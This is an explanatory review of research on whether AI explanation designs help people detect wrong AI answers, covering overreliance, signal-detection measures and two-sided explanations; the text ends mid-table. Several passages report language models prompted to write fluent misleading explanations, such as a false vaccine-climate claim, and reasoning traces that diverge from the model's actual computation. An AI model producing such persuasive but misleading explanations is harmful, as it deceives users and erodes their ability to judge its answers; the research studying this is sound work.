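# Explanation designs intended to help users detect wrong AI answers

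## Why do ordinary explanations leave wrong answers undetected?

AI systems such as chatbots usually support their answers with a paragraph of reasons, a list of steps, a summary of their "thinking" or highlighted words in a source text. Researchers who study how people work with AI call this supporting material an explanation. They use the term more loosely than in everyday speech, because an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. Developers and researchers have hoped that explanations would help people judge when to trust an answer. Experiments since 2020 have often found instead that people who see an explanation become more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it is right. Much of the later research aims to find designs that help people judge answers better.

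*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary case. A person reads a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, doubts it, and asks an AI assistant. The assistant confirms the headline, explaining that vaccine makers rely on lyophilization and chromatography, which produce carbon monoxide and so add to the climate impact.

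Lyophilization is freeze-drying, and chromatography separates the components of a mixture. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either contributes significant greenhouse gas emissions. To catch the error, a reader needs outside information about how much these processes emit compared with sources such as power stations or farming. Looking up the technical terms won't help, and it might make the explanation more convincing, since the reader will find that they are real. Even without outside knowledge, a reader could notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated facts, because emitting some gas does not make an industry the *leading* cause of anything. Several experiments offer evidence on whether readers notice flaws like this.

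A reader who believes the assistant here shows overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a correct one. Both matter because a design that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance but cause a lot of underreliance.

The vaccine explanation is one-sided because it gives reasons only for the AI's answer. Researchers have proposed several kinds of alternatives. Two-sided explanations give arguments for and against the same answer. Contrastive explanations give reasons why the answer is A rather than a named alternative B, and related designs show a rival answer beside the AI's. In AI debates, two models generate arguments for opposite sides, while an AI critic is a model used to find faults in an answer. Cognitive forcing adds an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer,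 for example by asking for their own answer first. Some designs aim to reduce the time and mental effort needed to check an answer. Evidence-only displays show only search results or quoted passages, without the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

Take some invented figures. An AI system is right 80% of the time. A justification that reads well comes with 95% of its right answers and also with 90% of its wrong ones. A reader who sees such a justification should then put the chance that the answer is right at

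0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81,

which is one percentage point more than before reading it. A reader who comes away much more convinced than that has learned almost nothing and changed their mind anyway. Now suppose that only half of the wrong answers came with a justification that reads well. The same calculation gives 88% for an answer with a good justification, and only about 29% for an answer with a bad one. At that point reading the explanation is worth the trouble. For catching errors, then, what counts is how often the explanation of a wrong answer looks worse than the explanation of a right one. Polishing all of them equally does nothing.

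Language models can write an argument for either side, so their explanations are likely to be unhelpful for detecting wrong answers. For their experiment, Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, headlines and had it complete either "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". They selected the better explanations and found no statistical difference between the honest and misleading ones in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

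People also tend to think they understand a text because it is easy to read. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that fluent text from an outside source makes people feel they understand more without improving their judgement as much. Even "placebic" explanations, which are phrased as reasons but contain no useful information, can influence how much people trust a system.

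An explanation may also have little to do with how the AI reached its answer. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and some products show users the trace or a shortened summary of it. Studies that Fernandes and colleagues cite found that such text can diverge from the internal computation behind the answer. A reader may then check the visible steps, find nothing wrong, and miss the real source of the error. Making the text more faithful to that computation would not be enough to solve the problem, because an accurate record of a mistaken inference can read as smoothly as that of a sound one.

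### What happens when people see the reasons

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) criticizes earlier experiments that had found that explanations improved people's decisions. In those experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together. In that setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they cannot spot any of its errors.

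Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with around 100 in each condition. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and some answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of reviews and 65% of LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

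One group on each task saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct LSAT options from a preparation book. The book had no arguments for the wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote them in the same brief style and tone. When the AI recommended a wrong option, participants who saw explanations therefore read a competent argument for it.

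People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than both the AI and unaided participants on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommendation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

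Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first explained the two leading answers instead of only the recommended one. The second, an "adaptive" version, explained the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low. Neither did significantly better than showing the confidence score alone. The adaptive version did make people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low. But on each set of reviews the AI was right on 18 of the 25 items below the confidence threshold, so general suspicion of those items would have led people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

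Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to see, and that participants learned from them to discount the AI. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, which made this learning much easier than it is for an ordinary chatbot user.

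Highlighted words explain little compared with the text language models now write. Fernandes and colleagues tested these written explanations with 559 people, who each solved ten LSAT-style problems with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the model's answer. A second group saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third group saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

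The researchers picked problems of which the models solved five out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would score about 5. To score higher, a person had to correct more wrong answers than they introduced. The answer-only group, which saw no explanation, averaged 6.18, the summary group 6.11 and the full-trace group 5.46. The full-trace group therefore improved on the model by about half a problem, compared with a little over one for the answer-only group.

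Participants showed little awareness of this. All three groups estimated that they had solved about eight problems, and the two groups that saw reasoning reported more trust in the AI than the answer-only group. In every group, participants were five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on a 100-point scale, and seeing the reasoning did not widen this gap.

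The full-trace result calls for caution because that group differed from the other two in more than the explanation it saw. GPT-5, which the other two groups used, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, to show full traces. Both models scored the same on the chosen problems, but their style and errors may have differed, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to get the answer. Comparing the answer-only and summary groups is cleaner because they used the same model. Summaries raised trust but did not change the score.

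The main analysis also combines problems the models got right with problems they got wrong. A lower score could therefore mean that people caught fewer wrong answers or that they rejected more right ones. Participants' accounts suggest that they missed errors. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the model as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%.

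Danry and colleagues separated the effect of a wrong verdict from that of the reasons given for it. Their 589 participants each rated the truth of 20 headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants got a bare verdict ("This is false") and others got a verdict with an explanation. The feedback was sometimes dishonest.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, increasing the verdict's effect by more than 40% in both cases.

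Misleading explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The team had not preregistered that comparison, and the difference may simply reflect how much room the ratings had to move. Someone who already rates a true headline as true can raise that rating only a little when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a misleading one disagrees.

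In the experiment, participants who did better on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were not detectably better protected against misleading explanations. Those who described themselves as knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a misleading explanation. However, the team had prompted the model to mislead and had selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. The results therefore apply to well-made misleading explanations, and those that accompany a chatbot's everyday mistakes may be less well made.

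### Signs of error that readers do notice

If everyday explanations of wrong answers are often flawed, readers could use those flaws to detect the errors, and Danry and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The team classed an explanation as logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever every statement in the explanation was true, and as invalid otherwise. Misleading explanations led to lower belief in false headlines when they were invalid than when they were valid (a regression coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). The team found no significant effect for true headlines (−0.31, p = 0.13) and concluded that bad logic weakens a misleading explanation only when the headline is false. But the two coefficients are nearly the same size, so a simpler reading is that invalid logic weakens misleading explanations in general, and that the data were too noisy to establish this for true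 headlines.

The vaccine example also has this sort of flaw, and it shows how limited the protection is. If the assistant had claimed that vaccine plants emit more than any other source, the argument would have been valid, and users could have found the error only by checking the facts.

Contradictions are easier to see. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, with a chatbot's answer and its reasoning. They had prepared sound and flawed versions of the reasoning for every question. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and correctly concludes that it is not a West Coast city.

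Participants accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed, and they trusted the flawed responses less. Some reported noticing the problem, and one wrote that the AI "kept making logical errors which made me distrust" it. Kim and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent.

People do react to bad reasoning, but only slightly. They still accepted six answers in seven when the reasoning had a deliberate flaw. In the Miami example, accepting was right because the answer is correct in both versions, so a participant who rejected it because of the muddled reasoning would have shown underreliance. The experiment is evidence that people notice flawed reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether they catch wrong answers.

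Sun and colleagues also varied a closing sentence in which the model sounded either sure or unsure of its reasoning. Acceptance was 96% with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. That 12-point difference is larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning, although the sentence carried no information about whether the reasoning was good. With 68 participants the exact sizes are uncertain, but readers who respond at least as strongly to tone as to content are easy to mislead.

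People are better at finding flaws when that is their task. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a 2026 paper on how people and reasoning models grade solutions, people were only 6% worse at grading solutions with flawed reasoning and valid answers than at solving such problems themselves.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects this kind of search. Their 50 participants, recruited through university classes, examined GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. In the error-finding task, each participant saw the reasoning for a single problem in six formats, some with one planted error, and had to pick the faulty step, report that there was none, or say that they could not tell.

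| Format | What the reader sees | Planted errors flagged | Correct step picked | False alarms on sound traces | Voted most helpful (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer, without a prompt to reason | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Step by step | A plain sequence of steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | Several chains of reasoning and how far they agree | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
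| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-most | Subproblems in order, each with its solution | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of thoughts | A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Participants flagged between 92% and 96% of the planted errors in every format, but the formats differed in how well people could locate the error. Among participants who named a step, 21 of 22 chose the correct one with plain steps, compared with 12 of 23 with the template format. Plan-and-solve got the most votes for overall helpfulness, but it did little better than the template at helping people locate the error.

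Lim and colleagues also stress that the formats people preferred produced more false alarms. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the lowest false-alarm rate (7.7%) reflects two false alarms and the highest (20.8%) reflects five, a difference of three responses.

The high detection rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The study's question raised the possibility of an error, and an answer of "I cannot determine" counted as flagging one. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a faulty version could stand out because it disagreed with a sound one. A chatbot user normally gets one version and has no particular reason to suspect it. In a separate part of the study, Lim and colleagues asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The average was 1.84 for the direct answer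 and 2.44 for plain steps, so participants were less inclined to check plain steps, even though they located errors best in that format.

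## How is better error detection told apart from a change in overall reliance?

A single score, like the one Fernandes and colleagues reported, does not distinguish a change in how many wrong answers people accept from a change in how many right ones they reject. Distinguishing them requires both h, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and f, the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Underreliance lowers h, and overreliance raises f.

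Researchers often report only overreliance or only underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, counted 13 studies that measured overreliance and 8 that measured underreliance. A study that reports only overreliance would not show a rise in underreliance.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Many designs raise both rates or lower both, so a way of weighing one against the other is needed. The usual tool is signal detection theory. Suppose that every answer, together with its explanation, convinces a reader to some degree. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts whatever is convincing enough to pass their acceptance threshold. How well they do then depends on how far apart the two groups lie and on where they put the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory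 to study when language models should act, gives the standard formulas for these two quantities:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong one. It is zero when people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The threshold c is negative when people accept answers readily and positive when they are reluctant to.

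Subtracting f from h would be simpler, but it would treat all percentage points as equal, when a point represents a larger shift near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Raising acceptance from 50% to 60% takes a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes more than a whole one.

In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and people see them in one of three interfaces. With interface A, they accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With B, they accept 75% and 35%, and with C, 90% and 35%. A decision counts as correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

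| Interface | h | f | d′ | c | Accuracy, 80 of 100 right | Accuracy, 50 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% | 65% |
| B | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 | 73% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 | 85% | 77.5% |

A and B differ almost only in threshold. People who use B accept far fewer wrong answers, but they would get nearly the same result with A if they were more suspicious of every answer. Only C makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference between h and f would have hidden how similar A and B are, since it is 30 points for A and 40 for B.

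The comparison of A and B depends on the assumption that both groups of answers follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can't check this with only one pair of rates per interface, but they can if they also ask people how sure they are and compute h and f at several levels of confidence.

A smaller problem arises when someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common fix, adding half a response to the count and one to the total. Someone who accepts none of four wrong answers then gets an f of 0.5/5, or 10%. With so few answers per person, the correction strongly affects d′, and individual values are very rough.

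### Why the share of wrong answers matters

If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Suppose a design makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. When 75% of the answers are right, accuracy rises by 5 points, although nobody has become better at spotting errors. When half are right, accuracy does not change, and when most are wrong, it falls.

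Something close to this happened in an experiment with used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation for each verdict. (Two further groups got either the separate verdicts or an explanation.)

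Accuracy was 61.8% in the group that saw only the verdict and 66.9% in the group that saw everything. The group that saw everything accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but it also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the verdict-only group and 0.38 for the other, so the two groups were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad. If half the advice had been wrong and people had accepted it at the same rates, the 5.1-point gain in accuracy would have shrunk to 0.6. Every group did worse than the AI alone, so participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its advice.

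Researchers can test for better discrimination directly by checking whether a design changes users' acceptance of right answers differently from their acceptance of wrong ones. Statisticians call this an interaction between the condition and the correctness of the answer. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made correct decisions more likely overall (p = 0.025, one-sided), but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.40). The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that explanations affected discrimination. The test doesn't rule out such an effect, though, because each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice and the estimate is imprecise.

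A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has the opposite bias and favors interfaces that make users more cautious. In the invented example, users are correct 80% of the time with A and 73% with B when 80 of the answers are right, but 65% with A and 70% with B when 50 are. A researcher who tested the interfaces on a balanced set would therefore recommend B, even though users would make more mistakes with B than with A if more than 62.5% of the AI's answers were right.

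There are still good reasons to use a balanced set. If nearly every answer is right, people see few errors and f is hard to estimate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, because a person who blindly trusts a near-perfect AI would look like a good judge. Such a study can estimate h and f well, and readers can then use them to calculate accuracy for a different share of wrong answers. The result is approximate because people may change their threshold once they notice how reliable the AI is. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite an experiment in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one.

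Schoeffer and colleagues also show that very different patterns of reliance can produce the same accuracy. In their hypothetical case, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accept half of each, for an accuracy of 50%. Two new designs each raise accuracy to 60%. People using the first accept 43% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, while people using the second accept 86% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones.

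Poor discrimination also limits the accuracy that any threshold can achieve. With a d′ of about 1 and 80 right answers in 100, the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of about 82%, two points more than accepting everything. At that threshold, people accept about 97% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, a stricter threshold makes sense even though it lowers accuracy.

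### False trust

Some studies report other measures, which can lead to different conclusions from h and f. One is false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented example with 80 right answers, people who use A accept 72 right and 12 wrong answers, so their false trust is 12/84, or 14%. It is 10% for B and 9% for C.

Users may well care most about false trust, because it is the chance that an answer they have just accepted is wrong. But it depends heavily on the share of wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, false trust with A rises to 40% without any change in how people judge them. It also doesn't count the right answers that people reject, so someone who accepts only one answer out of 100 has a false trust of zero if that answer is right.

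False trust can fall even while people accept more wrong answers, as happened in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Participants who saw only the AI's answer to hard exam problems accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also read a one-sided explanation accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Because the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by more, false trust by the paper's own formula was lower with the explanation (43.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). The paper nevertheless describes explanations of this kind as increasing false trust compared with the answer alone. Acceptance of wrong answers did rise, but by less than four points, which is well within chance for groups of 25 people.

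### Measures that use a person's first answer

Accepting a right answer does not always mean that the AI helped. The person may have thought the same already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and they compute two shares:

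- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, RAIR and 1 − RSR are h and f, respectively, restricted to these disagreements, so RAIR and RSR also change with the threshold. For example, a person who never changes their initial answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%.

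Schemmer and colleagues tried out the measures with 199 people telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. The AI's advice was right for half of the 16 reviews. Participants who got the advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which looks more like a general habit of sticking to their first answer.

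A second group also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), and their RSR was 69.5%, not significantly different (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the highlights did more than make people rely on the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly. This doesn't follow, because one change can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The gap between switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice was about 7 points larger with highlights. The published standard errors are about 3 points for each of the four rates, so the standard error of that 7-point increase is roughly 6 points if the rates are independent. The highlights may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the data are also compatible with no help.

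The same kind of analysis on a larger scale suggests that once people have formed a view, they are often reluctant to switch to the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which indicates that people only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about 0.6, which indicates a general reluctance to switch.

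Separating the two quantities also shows what would help on a given task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, people and AI were both highly accurate and the threshold was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination would have made much difference. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. They had thought explanations might raise d′ and lower c, but found no clear pattern in either.

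RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the AI start from the same answer. This is often harmless, but it excludes cases in which both are wrong. If someone already believed the false headline about vaccines and the climate and the assistant confirmed it, neither measure would count that as reliance on a wrong answer, although a good explanation should help that person too.

Both measures also require users to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, but chatbot users often ask because they don't have one. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and that people who have to state a first guess may anchor on it. Asking for a first guess is a form of cognitive forcing, so the measurement can change the behaviour being measured.

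### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

All of these measures grade a decision by whether the AI's answer turned out to be correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections. The first is that a person cannot know whether their reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. The second is that two identical cases can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. On the outcome-graded view, the bank was right to follow the AI's advice for the first applicant and wrong to follow it for the second, although it could not have told them apart.

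They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts an answer from an AI they can expect to outperform them, and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and accepts the AI's answer has relied on it appropriately, even if this is the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong.

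People who know only the AI's track record do best by always accepting its answers or always rejecting them. If they know something about the particular case, they can also judge when to accept and when to reject. Fok and Weld mention photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. An explanation could in principle add to such knowledge, but Fok and Weld argue that it rarely does unless it lets people verify the answer.

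The distinction helps avoid blaming individual users unfairly, but it cannot replace h and f. A person who accepts every answer from the 99.999% AI follows an excellent strategy but detects no errors. Grading reliance by strategy therefore doesn't show whether an explanation has made errors easier to see, whereas h and f do, as long as they are averaged over many answers and not used to judge single decisions.

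Fok and Weld prefer to judge a design by how well people and AI perform together, and one of their examples shows why detecting errors isn't enough. An AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. Two users, Avery and Blake, can always tell whether it is right, and they classify the image themselves when it is wrong. Working with the AI raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to only 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%, because rejecting a wrong answer reveals the right one only when there are two possible answers, as in the used-car study. So a study with many possible answers should report the accuracy of the final decisions as well as h and f.

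### What to check in a study

- What share of the answers was wrong? Accuracy and false trust carry over only to settings with a similar share.
- Could people look things up? Palod and colleagues chose exam problems that their participants were unlikely to be able to solve, so that people would have to depend on the explanation. A user with a search engine is in a different position.
- Did people gain anything by judging well? Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a base payment of $3. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50, so their participants had no financial reason to look hard for errors.
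- How many judgements of wrong answers lie behind f? Twenty-five people who each see four wrong answers give 100. Even if all of these are independent, two groups of that size have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
- Did the researchers test the interaction between condition and correctness? Separate tests on right and wrong answers, one significant and one not, do not show that people got better at telling them apart.

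## Do arguments for and against an answer help people judge it?

One-sided explanations persuade partly because readers don't see the case against the answer. A two-sided explanation includes it, so readers can compare the arguments. But if the model argues both sides equally well, the comparison doesn't help readers judge the answer, and the second argument only makes them less willing to accept any answer.

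### How researchers generate the two sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to help people check claims. For each claim, a search program retrieved ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The researchers gave the model the claim and these paragraphs, and used separate prompts to ask for a short explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. Readers saw the two explanations side by side, but not the Wikipedia text or the model's own verdict. For one-sided explanations, the researchers gave the model the same paragraphs and asked whether the claim was true, so those explanations included a verdict.

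The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time with the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and 59.5% without them. But for nearly one claim in five, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed to settle it.

Palod and colleagues used a different method for their exam problems. Participants saw the answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Another model, DeepSeek V3, then listed reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, using up to 250 words for each list and no retrieved text. Unlike an argument against a true-or-false claim, which supports the opposite verdict, an argument against one answer to a physics problem need not support any other answer.

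Showing people arguments both for and against a claim can still mislead them. One claim that Si and colleagues used was that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave the correct rank, but its argument for the claim repeated the false one. Both arguments were fluent, gave the same number of wins and cited Wikipedia. Nothing in either argument showed which rank was right, and the false one misled some participants.

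Other bad arguments are easier to reject. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by inferring from proposals for future missions that several spacecraft had already been there. It also said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can dismiss both points without knowing any astronomy.

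On the exam problems, the arguments against an answer could be objections that would fit almost any calculation. In the example that Palod and colleagues publish, the AI has evaluated an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer describe mistakes that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution or getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step, but the answer contains none of them. Readers will see this if they can do the integral themselves, but otherwise they will just see a paragraph of technical doubts.

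### Fact-checking with both sides

Si and colleagues tested their explanations on claims that people had written from Wikipedia facts to fool other people. They recruited 80 participants, 16 for each of five displays, and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. The instructions discouraged participants from searching the internet.

The table below splits their accuracy by whether ChatGPT's one-sided verdict on the claim was right. For d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) and c (their acceptance threshold), a judgement counts as acceptance if it matched this verdict. For example, people who were correct on 35% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts.

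| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right (p = 0.008). Si and colleagues report both changes as significant and conclude that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance but have a drawback. This is probably because the two groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′), but readers of two-sided explanations had a much higher threshold for accepting an answer (c).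 Readers of one-sided explanations could have got nearly the same result by being more suspicious of every explanation.

Hiding the verdict may explain some of that shift, because people can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen. The two-sided group's threshold was also close to that of people who saw only the claim. Si and colleagues added an opposing argument and removed the verdict at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

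These values of d′ are rough, partly because they come from rates averaged over people, and averaging can understate discrimination when people have different thresholds. Suppose one person accepts 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of about 1, but their averaged rates give a d′ of only 0.64. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, which is why even participants who saw only the claim had a d′ of 0.25.

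The sample was also small, and each participant saw only four or five claims on which ChatGPT was wrong. Judging from the published spread between participants, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so even the gap between 0.74 and 0.95 could easily be due to chance. The data show a clear shift in threshold, but they are too noisy to show whether the second argument also improved discrimination a little or harmed it.

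At ChatGPT's level of accuracy, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations makes people less accurate overall. If 78 out of 100 verdicts are right, the rates in the table mean that the switch leads people to reject about five more wrong verdicts and about 11 more right ones. Their overall accuracy falls from about 76% to 69%, while accepting every verdict would give 78%. By the same calculation, two-sided explanations improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper, tries to limit the loss of accuracy by showing counter-explanations only when the user's trust is high.

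Two-sided explanations also did no better than plain Wikipedia passages. People were slightly more accurate with the passages when ChatGPT was right and about equally accurate when it was wrong. The advantage of explanations was speed, with people taking about one minute per claim with a one-sided explanation and two and a half with the passages. Showing an explanation and the passages together took 2.7 minutes and gave no significant gain over the passages alone. When the explanation shown with the passages was wrong, participants who still answered correctly mostly relied on the passages (63.5%).

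*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) partly replicates the comparison of passages with one-sided explanations. Participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, retrieved passages or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at similar quality. They were also quick with the explanations, but relied on them too much and were less accurate. The experiment did not include two-sided explanations, so it gives no evidence on whether these help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

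### Exam problems that the reader cannot solve

The experiment by Palod and colleagues is a more direct test because everyone saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. It assigned 25 people to each display. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of those answers were wrong. The last column shows what accuracy would be at the same rates if the AI were right 80% of the time.

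| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy, half right | Accuracy, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.1% | 57.5% |
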